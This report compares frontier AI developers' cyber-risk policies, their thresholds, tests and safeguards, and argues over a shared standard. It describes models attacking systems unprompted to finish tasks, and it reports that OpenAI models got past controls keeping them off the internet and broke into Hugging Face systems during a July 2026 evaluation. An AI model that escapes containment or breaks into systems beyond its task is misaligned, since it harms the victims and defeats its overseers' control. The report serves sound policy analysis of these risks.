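# One Cyber-Risk Standard or Many for Frontier AI Developers

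## What cyber-risk policies for frontier AI are, and what a single standard could mean

A cyber-risk policy for frontier AI is a company's published account of how it judges and limits the risk that its models help with, or carry out, cyberattacks. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build them mostly cover cyber risk in a longer document that also covers biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. This report uses "developer policy" for all of them.

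Each company writes its own policy, sets its own limits and decides whether a model has reached them. People disagree about whether one shared standard should replace this arrangement or add to it. The debate is confusing because "a single standard" can mean anything from an agreed glossary to a government veto over releases. In the broad sense, a shared standard is any set of definitions, tests or requirements that several developers follow, whoever writes it and whether or not it is binding.

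Any limit on an AI model's cyber skills hinders defenders as well as attackers. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) raises this difficulty near the beginning. The Forum (FMF) is an industry body, founded in 2023, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

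### Three dangers under one name

In the simplest case, someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack. For example, a criminal might have it write ransomware, or an intelligence service might have it search a power company's software for vulnerabilities.

A model might also attack without anyone telling it to, for instance because breaking into a computer is the quickest way to finish an unrelated task. OpenAI lists dangers it studies but does not yet set thresholds for. One is the ability to carry through a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human" (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025, by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models). If a customer orders an attack, it is still misuse even when the model carries it out alone. The two dangers draw on the same skills, so one test can inform a developer about both,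 but the remedies differ because closing a customer's account does nothing about a model that attacks unprompted inside the developer's own test environment, before it has any customers.

The third danger is theft of the model itself. A model's weights are the trained parameters that determine its outputs, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's refusals or monitoring. Theft is an attack on the developer, whereas the argument over a common cyber-risk standard is about the other two dangers, misuse and unprompted attack. Theft matters to that argument only because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model has to secure the weights, or its other precautions are worth little. METR found security for the weights in eleven of the twelve policies it compared, while the FMF left the protection of models out of its cyber report. Theft is not a concern for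 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify such a model without any oversight from the company that made it.

### Four steps, and a mail server

Most developer policies follow the same four steps. Suppose a small accountancy firm has put off updating its mail server, which has a flaw the manufacturer announced last month.

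The developer starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might attack what, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Here the attacker is someone with no training who wants a ransom. He can read the announcement but cannot turn it into a program that breaks in. A model that removes this bottleneck changes who can attack. The FMF advises developers to write out the whole chain of steps in an attack, look for such bottlenecks, and state what they assume about the attacker's skill and resources. Real policies are meant to prevent much larger disasters than an attack on one firm's mail. The FMF suggests studying NotPetya and the Morris Worm, two historic outbreaks of malicious software, as precedents.

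The next element is a threshold, which the developer sets in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers more tests or safeguards, such as the ability to enable an untrained person to turn a published flaw into a working break-in. The usual measure of such help is uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. An outcome threshold describes the harmful event rather than the ability, such as the takeover of a fully updated office network from start to finish. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Some frameworks outside cyber also have a compute threshold, which treats the computing power used for training as a proxy for ability.

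None of these thresholds is clearly best. In the FMF's comparison, compute is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. Risk thresholds are based on the right quantity, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capability thresholds fall between the two and are the most common kind in cyber. Two capability thresholds recur across the member firms' policies: giving significant help to people with little expertise, and carrying out a complete attack with no human intervention. Nearly every firm also pays special attention to zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

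Then the developer runs an evaluation to measure what the model can do. For the mail server, testers could put a copy on an isolated network and let the model try to break in. A cyber range is a larger version of this test, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts an attack of many steps. To measure uplift, researchers can give the model to one group of novices and only a search engine to another, and compare how far each group gets. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the tools, prompting and training that testers give a model so that it shows its full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Cyber ranges can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they may have no defenders. The FMF advises judging from many results together, though it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

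The last step is the safeguard, which is any measure that stops people, or the model itself, from using a dangerous ability. A developer can train the model to refuse, monitor customers' requests, or offer the strongest abilities only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. Developers tend to combine several of these measures because attackers keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that make a model's safeguards fail.

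The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the logic of these policies as "if-then": if a model crosses a threshold, safeguards must be in place before it goes further. The developer must then decide whether the risk that remains with those safeguards is acceptable, and against what baseline. The baseline could be the state of the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or whatever rival models already make possible. If it is rival models, many small steps, each harmless compared with the last, can add up to a large one. The Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question on which common practice across the industry would help.

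### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first company piloted one in September of that year. By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, British ministers encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices to compare them with. Officials presented the list as a menu and said they did not want to mandate a particular combination. One item on it contains the beginnings of a common standard. Officials wrote that a threshold should rest on observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. They added that the science of evaluation was too young to supply tests that would reliably catch every danger.

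The next step came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but also Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
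- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where no mitigation keeps the risk below the threshold;
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Under the voluntary commitments, all sixteen companies would have a policy with the same rough outline, but each would decide its contents. A company could define its thresholds by the model's abilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which it released the model. It would take advice from its home government "as appropriate".

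The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes supporters of the commitments who hoped for different things. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. Yi Zeng of the Center for Long-term AI in China wanted thresholds to be "interoperable", which is a weaker demand than making them identical. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought regulation would have to accompany them because they were voluntary. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised their emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

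The deadline led more companies to publish policies. METR compared three in August 2024, and METR (2025) added nine more in its March edition. In December it again counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen. Six of the original sixteen are not on METR's list, although two of those, IBM and Samsung, published similar documents that METR did not count.

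Not every policy includes all four steps, either. All twelve firms describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and an intention to draw out a model's full ability during tests in seven. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and did worst on securing their model weights.

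### What developers could share

Asking whether there should be a single standard combines two questions that have separate answers. One is what the developers would have in common, which has at least six layers.

- **Vocabulary.** Policies speak of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the FMF admits that each developer has to use its own judgment about what the words mean. An agreed definition would already be a standard of sorts.
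- **Threat models.** Firms could plan for the same attackers and the same targets.
- **Thresholds.** The same level of ability, or the same outcome, would trigger action everywhere.
- **Tests.** Firms would run the same tasks with the same elicitation. At present they prepare their models differently, so one company's score is hard to compare with another's.
- **Safeguards.** Crossing a line would oblige every firm to have the same protections in place, or equally strong ones.
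- **The decision to release.** Someone other than the developer would have a say in whether the model goes out, or all developers would apply one rule.

Firms that agree on one layer of a policy can still differ on the next. Two firms can adopt identically worded thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about similar models because one tested more thoroughly. They can also run the same test but set different cutoff scores.

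The other question is who adopts the standard. Each firm can do so alone, by copying what it thinks is good in a rival's policy. An industry body can write a common text, as the FMF has begun to do, or a formal standards organisation can take on the work. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) points to a project at INCITS, an American information technology standards body, on a framework for managing the risks particular to frontier AI. A government can legislate, or it can invite developers to submit their models to its own experts, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, or the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

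A standard adopted by a government can be less uniform in content than one adopted privately. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it, but lets each one define the thresholds that trigger action, so these can differ from firm to firm. A private agreement could in principle set the same numerical threshold for every developer.

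Someone can also favor more sharing at some layers than at others. Meserole, who directs the FMF, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that work to develop common standards for managing these risks should continue. In the same testimony he called for a diverse collection of evaluations, because no single benchmark or method captures what a model can do in cyber. These positions are compatible, since several different tests are more likely to catch a dangerous ability than one test that everybody has learned to pass, provided the firms mean the same thing by "dangerous". It is also coherent to want one common set of tests, so that outsiders can compare models, while leaving each company free to choose its own safeguards.

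Separating the two questions reveals four positions. They differ mainly in who adopts the standard, and each tends to favour particular layers.

1. **Leave each developer its own policy.** Firms may borrow from one another and agree on terms, but thresholds, tests and decisions stay with them. Bengio and colleagues supply one reason when they observe that the present variety hampers standardisation but may reveal which approaches work best.
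2. **Let the industry agree on a standard.** Developers settle the vocabulary, the threat models and perhaps the thresholds among themselves, through the FMF or a standards body, and each firm applies the result to its own models.
3. **Have a government test models before release.** The common element is an outside examiner with its own tests and, possibly, classified knowledge of real attackers. Companies take part by invitation, and the final decision can remain theirs.
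4. **Make requirements binding by law.** At the thin end, the law compels each firm to publish a policy and keep to it. At the thick end, it fixes the thresholds and safeguards and gives a regulator power to stop a release.

A person can hold more than one of these positions, at once or in sequence. Hendrycks treated voluntary promises as groundwork for law, and a legislature could write an industry standard into a statute. The positions differ on two factual questions. The first is whether anyone can measure cyber capability well enough to set a common threshold. The second is whether rules, shared or separate, hold up when firms compete and cover the developers that matter.

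## How developers' cyber policies differ today

The effect of a shared standard depends on how much developers' current policies differ. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are the easiest to compare because each has a published policy that treats cyberattack as a severe risk, and the Forum compared their thresholds in a February 2026 report. The table below condenses that comparison, which uses the policies' wording as of January 2026, and adds Anthropic's changes since then. The Forum included only thresholds on which it saw consensus, so a firm may have others.

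### The thresholds

| Developer | Type | Whose ability rises | Attack | Target | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capability, one level | A moderately skilled person's, for example someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Not specified | More assessment, more safeguards or both |
| Anthropic | Capability, one level | Not specified | Sophisticated destructive attacks, for example with chains of zero-days, complex malware or hard-to-detect intrusions | Not specified | Nothing: the policy of July 2026 has no cyber threshold |
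| Google DeepMind | Capability, one level | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified | More assessment, more safeguards or both |
| Meta | Outcome, three separate outcomes | Not specified; the model acts automatically in outcomes 1 and 2 | 1: takeover of a network from start to finish. 2: finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them. 3: fraud on a large scale | 1: a corporate network with every patch installed and multi-factor login. 2: popular, well-secured software. 3: people and companies | More assessment, more safeguards or both |
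| Microsoft | Capability, four levels | Medium: a low-skilled person's. High: a low-to-medium-skilled person's. Critical: a low-skilled person's or a well-resourced expert's | Medium: simple phishing and deception. High: highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: exploiting major flaws, or new and effective strategies | High: includes critical infrastructure. Critical: hardened targets, in the expert's case | More assessment, more safeguards or both |
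| OpenAI | Capability, two levels | Not specified | High: automated attacks from start to finish, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: zero-day exploits of every severity without human help, or new attack strategies worked out from a single goal | High: reasonably hardened targets. Critical: hardened ones, including many critical systems | Stronger safeguards |

Under the January wording, cyber capability is a formal trigger at Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At Anthropic, it is now at most a capability the company monitors.

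Amazon and Microsoft define the danger mainly by whom the model helps. Meta and OpenAI define it only by what the model does, so a model that carries out a whole attack crosses their threshold even if a beginner couldn't steer it. Microsoft's policy also has an unusual clause about well-resourced experts. The Frontier Model Forum observed that policies generally don't address highly skilled attackers, although these attackers may be the most able to do great harm.

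Small differences in wording can change whether a model meets a developer's threshold. Amazon's threshold requires a model to help someone both find new flaws and automate their exploitation, while OpenAI sets out two routes to each level and requires only one. Amazon also counts only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide, and this baseline moves. If a rival releases a strong open-weight model, Amazon's own model may stop giving "material" extra help even though it hasn't changed.

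Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to classify. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a capability threshold, but it is defined in terms of expected harm, the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. That makes it close to a risk threshold, and just as hard to estimate. A model that helps a great many beginners a little could do more damage than one that helps a single gang a lot, and an advantage of using expected harm is that it covers both cases. The Forum regards how to treat such cumulative help as an open question.

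### What changed during 2026

The FMF took Anthropic's threshold from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025). Anthropic replaced that version with a complete rewrite eleven days after the FMF's report came out. The new table of thresholds, in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but has no row for cyberattack. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers the same four subjects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revised thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, but none for cyber.

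Anthropic reserves this policy for the catastrophes it ranks highest, such as threats to human existence, and addresses other legal duties in separate documents. A cyber threshold could appear in one of those, such as the framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires. Under the policy, Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports must cover the four dangers in the table, and Anthropic may add others. The sabotage row covers a model's unprompted attacks only if they would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that broke into a company's server to finish a task would fall well short of that.

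Anthropic still blocks many security tasks for ordinary customers of its Claude models but opens them in three tiers to organisations and researchers it has checked, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests, but Anthropic still blocks the most dangerous acts, such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access is for a small group with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government.

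Anthropic tested its access tiers on a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts and the model succeeded in the other four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model succeeded in 34. The safeguards therefore make a large difference to anyone who sends the tasks as written, but these figures do not measure how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, which an attacker would also try.

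No threshold governs these restrictions, so Anthropic can tighten or relax them without revising its policy or declaring that a model has crossed one. It relaxed them for verified defenders in October 2026. Outsiders have no published rule for judging whether that decision was sensible.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a coming model, Astra, might reach Critical, its highest cyber-risk level. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did, the first time it had applied that level to a model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the designation means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards, so it restricts a model at the Critical level, but the designation does not by itself rule out a release.

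The thresholds that produced this judgment may not last. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company also extended its monitoring, with an overhead of about 20% of compute, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

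In November OpenAI set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. Before employees use a model in their daily work, OpenAI adds classifiers (automatic filters) against cyber misuse. On release it adds investigations of suspicious accounts and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders.

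During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main one involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a threshold that applied only to release would not have covered it.

OpenAI also offers its strongest cyber abilities only to vetted defenders, through a programme called Daybreak. The two companies therefore use much the same safeguard, though only one has a cyber threshold in its main policy. This suggests that a standard for safeguards might be easier to agree on than a standard for thresholds.

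### One model under six policies

Suppose a developer has three results for a new model. On a cyber range, the model completes a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It finds some zero-day vulnerabilities when an expert directs it. In a controlled trial, novices using the model do hardly better than novices using a search engine. Readers can compare these results with the January wording of each policy.

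The simulated attack matters most to Meta and OpenAI. Meta's first outcome is the takeover of a fully patched corporate network, and OpenAI's High level covers automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. If the testers left old flaws open on the simulated machines, the attack is weak evidence that the model has crossed either firm's threshold, but if they patched everything, the model appears to have crossed both. Even then, the firms might disagree about whether the same simulated network was well defended, because the Frontier Model Forum finds little consensus on what counts as best-practice security.

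None of the six texts gives a success rate. Meta requires "reliable" exploitation for its second outcome but has no such requirement for its first. A developer could fairly call a method that fails seven times in ten unreliable, but it would still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed break-in may alert the defender, so these figures are too high for a well-monitored network.

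The zero-days are weaker evidence under Meta's and OpenAI's policies, because both describe automated discovery and an expert had to direct the search. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, but the developer tested only an expert and novices, so it can't tell whether the model meets that threshold. Anthropic's old wording did not specify a type of user and covered attacks that a model would "significantly enhance or automate", so help to an expert could satisfy it.

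Under Microsoft's policy, the model might qualify as Critical without qualifying as High. It is above the Low level because it can clearly carry out an attack. High requires meaningful help to people of low to medium skill, but the trial found little benefit for novices and did not test people of medium skill. Critical includes a clause about experts who develop new and effective strategies against hardened targets, which the model might meet if the zero-days were in such targets and the expert had ample resources. Microsoft presumably did not intend this result, and a reviewer there could read each level as requiring the one below it and assign a lower level.

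Google DeepMind needs an estimate of the added harm, which none of the three tests provides. To produce one, someone would have to guess how many attackers would use the model, how much more often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. Two careful teams could do this and disagree about whether the added harm is "severe".

| Policy | Result for the invented model | What would decide it |
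|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Open | A trial with moderately skilled people |
| Anthropic, January wording | Arguably crossed | Whether the help to experts is "significant" and the attack "destructive" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold to cross | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Open | An estimate of expected harm |
| Meta | Outcome 1 open; 2 not shown; 3 untested | How well the testers secured the range, and whether 3 in 10 is enough |
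| Microsoft | High not shown; Critical possible | A trial with medium-skilled people, and the kind of system in which the zero-days were |
| OpenAI | High if the range was reasonably hardened; Critical not shown | How well the testers secured the range, and whether the attack strategy was new |

No firm would act on the novice trial alone. The results leave room for doubt on everything else. Knowing how well the testers secured the range and how much the model helps people of medium skill would remove much of that doubt. Developers could agree to report both without agreeing on any threshold, though they would still reach different verdicts in some cases. For example, if the range was well secured, OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards for this model, while Anthropic's main policy would require nothing on cyber grounds.

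### The tests

The firms also test for dangerous cyber abilities in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum compiled the public cyber benchmarks that each firm cites in the documents it publishes with its models.

| Benchmark | Year | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| CTIBench | 2024 | Amazon |
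| CyberMetric | 2024 | Amazon |
| SECURE | 2024 | Amazon |
| SecBench | 2024 | Microsoft |
| CVE-Bench | 2025 | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | 2025 | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | 2025 | Meta |

Seven of the nine benchmarks are cited by only one firm. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six firms, only six have a benchmark in common, and Microsoft shares none. One of the two shared benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can repair faults in real software, a skill related to attacking software but distinct from it. The other, Cybench, is the only attack benchmark that more than one firm cites, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind cites it.

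The list somewhat overstates the difference. The Forum calls it non-comprehensive, and it leaves out private tests, cyber ranges and trials with people, on which firms may be more alike. Even when developers use the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again shortly before release. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 0, 4 or 34 of its 50 attempts, depending on which safeguards were active. A score therefore means little unless the developer states which safeguards were active during the test.

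### A grade for the policies

The comparison so far covers six firms and one kind of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the entire policies of twelve firms. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and published their grades in December 2025. They graded each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. For each criterion, the graders recorded a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

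The scores were low, ranging from 8% for the Canadian firm Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The graders then combined the best score any firm had earned on each criterion into a hypothetical policy, which scored 54%. Each commitment in that policy already exists at some company, so Stelling and colleagues conclude that firms could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Copying from existing policies would improve governance more than the analysis and evaluation of risk. The assembled policy scored 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, against a median of 17%. No firm reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, which the graders attribute to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without measurable conditions. Developers therefore have a good model to copy for appointing a risk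 officer but hardly any for defining a cyber threshold, so a shared threshold would need new work as well as a choice among existing texts.

The grades are limited evidence about safety because they measure whether a policy document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's access tiers, for example, would earn little credit unless the policy promised them. Scoring also involves judgment. The ideal behind the criteria comes from an earlier framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos is also one of the graders, so another team might choose different criteria or weights. The study gives no separate grade for cyber risk. Its grades can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's leading score is for a policy that the company replaced less than three months later, in the rewrite that also made its old promise to pause depend partly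 on its competitors.

### What is already common

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on the two thresholds that recur in its members' policies, non-expert uplift and autonomous attack. This seems right as a description of what worries the firms. Both dangers are familiar in the field, and either would greatly increase the number of attacks that defenders face, because non-expert uplift adds attackers and autonomous attacks don't need human ones.

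The texts only partly fit that description. Only Amazon and Microsoft mention a person of limited skill, and Amazon's example has studied the subject to undergraduate level. Only Meta and OpenAI explicitly describe an automated attack from start to finish, although Anthropic's old wording came close. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover either danger but mentions neither. The two thresholds also don't fit a model that makes experts much more dangerous but gives novices little help and still needs someone to direct it. In the January table, only Microsoft's clause on well-resourced experts was written for that case.

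## What a shared cyber-risk framework would contain

Frontier developers' cyber policies could have far more in common than they do now, with each developer still deciding when to release its models. Most of the material for a common text is in the Frontier Model Forum's cyber report of February 2026, which covers threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards. The report describes what the Forum's six member firms do and where they agree, so it binds nobody. It has less on who should get early access, and very little on reporting incidents or when to revise the rules.

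A shared cyber framework could have some parts that are identical for every developer and others that each firm fills in. METR (2025) released an example developer policy, drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that similarly mixes finished wording with placeholders. The table shows one way to divide the parts, in the order a developer would reach them.

| Part | Same for everyone | Left to the developer | Still undefined |
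|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compute screen and reference model | Assessing smaller models too | How big a gain in ability is "material" |
| Threat models | A core set of scenarios | Extra scenarios for its own products | How to count slight help to many attackers |
| Thresholds | Non-expert uplift and autonomous attack | Earlier warning levels | "Significant" uplift and "state of the art" security |
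| Tests | Core tasks, timing, disclosure of elicitation | Extra tests and its own best elicitation | How a score translates into risk |
| Weighing results | Which combinations count as crossing | Declaring a threshold crossed sooner | The right combination |
| Safeguards | A minimum strength | The mix of measures | How strong is strong enough |
| Access | Public criteria and duties | Decisions on individual applicants | Who coordinates and who pays |
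| Incidents | What to report, to whom and how fast | Its own investigation | Whether a model's unprompted attacks count |
| Revision | A date and a list of triggers | Tightening its own rules earlier | Who may change the text |

### Which models it covers

A full cyber assessment takes substantial resources, so developers need a simple way to decide which models require one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the amount of computing power used in training. If it exceeds a set threshold, the developer compares the model with a reference model, an existing model whose abilities testers already know. If the new model is materially more capable in ways that matter for cyber, such as programming, the developer assesses it in full.

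A small model trained on a large model's answers can be more capable than expected for its compute, which is a reason to run the comparison on some smaller models too.

The Forum doesn't define a "material" change or say who should pick the reference model, and the choice of reference model can determine whether a release gets a full assessment. Suppose a 10% improvement on an agreed score triggers a full assessment, and each developer compares a new model with its own previous model. Five successive 8% improvements would trigger no full assessment, even though together they raise the score by about 47% (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47). If the reference model instead stayed the same until the next revision of the framework, the second release would trigger an assessment because its score would be about 17% above the reference (1.08² ≈ 1.17).

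The framework would also have to specify when coverage of a model begins. If coverage began when a developer first gave a model tools and access to a network, it would include unreleased research models, such as the main one in the Hugging Face break-in.

### A common set of threat models

Each scenario, on the Frontier Model Forum's advice, should specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Security professionals already have catalogues for much of this. The Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into stages, MITRE ATT&CK lists attackers' tactics and techniques, and STRIDE sorts threats by type. For the attack on the accountancy firm's mail server, an entry might look like this:

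- **Attacker:** one criminal with no training and little money.
- **Target:** small firms that haven't installed last month's patch.
- **Bottleneck:** turning the manufacturer's announcement into a working break-in.
- **Damage:** several days of lost business at each of a few thousand firms.
- **Test:** whether novices with the model get past the bottleneck more often than novices with a search engine.

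The test line connects the scenario to the rest of the framework. The Forum only asks firms to consider mapping scenarios to tests, but a common standard should probably require it. Otherwise a company can publish an alarming list of scenarios and then run whichever benchmarks it already has.

The core set should include at least one skilled and well-funded attacker, since present policies mostly leave such attackers out. They could still do harm even if, as the Forum suggests in explaining the omission, experts gain less from a model in the short run and state-backed groups pay more attention to international norms.

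Developers would still need their own scenarios. A firm whose model operates a customer's web browser faces different risks from one that sells a programming assistant. If every firm planned only for the shared list, they would all miss any attack it left out, so firms could be asked to report any scenario they add. Annual data on real break-ins, such as the security firm Mandiant's *M-Trends*, would show which scenarios on the list are out of date.

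### Two thresholds and two undefined words

The framework would share the two thresholds on which the Forum sees a consensus: giving significant help to people with little expertise, and carrying out a complete attack without human intervention. Firms could add their own lower thresholds as early warnings. Several already have tiers that trigger action well before a model becomes intolerably dangerous.

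Developers who agree on the pair could still disagree about what counts as "significant". If 5% of novices in a trial complete an attack with a search engine and 15% complete it with the model, a firm could make the effect sound large by saying the model tripled the success rate, or small by saying it added ten percentage points. The number of people who would try also matters. A ten-point increase means 10,000 more successful attackers if 100,000 people try, but only 20 more if 200 try.

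Another difficulty is that the Frontier Model Forum counts any meaningful reduction in "expertise, resources, or time" as uplift. A model that cuts a month's work to a day without changing the success rate might therefore qualify. The Forum suggests that a consensus on what "significant" means may be useful.

The framework could define significant uplift as at least doubling novices' success rate on an agreed set of tasks, or halving the time they need, compared with the tools freely available at its last revision. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but two firms with the same trial results would have to reach the same verdict, which they don't have to do today.

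"State of the art" security has the same problem, and the Forum suggests that firms may need to agree on what it is. A standards body could help by publishing the specification of a reference network, with every patch installed up to a set date, multi-factor login, and staff or software watching for intruders. "Hardened target" would then mean that network, and a developer could no longer argue after a test that its test network was weaker than a real company's. The specification would age quickly and need replacing whenever the framework is revised.

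### Tests, with the conditions stated

No single kind of test covers both thresholds. Autonomous attack has to be tested on a cyber range, and measuring non-expert uplift requires a controlled trial with people, because an automated test can't measure how much a person benefits. The core test set would need both, along with some cheaper tests that developers can run often.

The cheapest realistic option is the capture-the-flag exercise, a self-contained security puzzle in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum lists as weaknesses that testers tell the model exactly what to look for, which real attackers are not told, and that the model may have seen published solutions during training. Models may also have seen the answers to question-and-answer benchmarks, which stop being informative once every model scores near the top. Keeping part of the test set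 secret would help with leaked answers. Red-team exercises, in which security experts probe the model however they like, can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but they are hard to replicate at another firm.

Elicitation still differs from one developer to the next. It would be better for a common framework to require two runs than to impose a single set-up. The first run would use a common set-up, so that scores could be compared between firms. Because a set-up that suits one model may hold another back, the second would use the developer's best effort, and its results would be used to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. For both runs, the developer would report the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and which safeguards were active.

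A framework could also require developers to test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and close to release. The first results would help determine whether the model crosses the threshold, and the later ones would measure how much the safeguards help. Another test before employees start using the model would cover the risks of internal use. The framework would also need to specify the languages used in testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a July 2026 brief on testing for cyber and other severe risks in several languages.

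Even with all this in place, the Forum considers it an open question how to infer real-world risk from test scores, and a common test set wouldn't answer it.

### A rule for weighing the results

As evidence for a decision on the thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether the model does any of five things significantly better than other available resources:

1. help to plan an attack, for example by gathering information on a target;
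2. find a new zero-day exploit, or help someone find one;
3. develop complex malware, or help with it;
4. gain wider access inside a system after the first break-in;
5. carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

The Forum does not specify which combination of results is enough. A common rule would have to, and the choice makes a big difference. Suppose each check catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others.

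| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | over 99.9% | 41% |
| At least two | 99.3% | 8% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

On these made-up numbers, "at least two" is clearly the best rule. It would do worse in practice because the checks don't err independently. If testers elicit a model's capabilities badly, it will tend to fail all five. The checks also shouldn't count equally, since a model that can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target has crossed the autonomous threshold whatever the other results, while help with planning is only weak evidence. So a sensible rule might treat a complete attack as sufficient alone and otherwise require at least two of the other checks.

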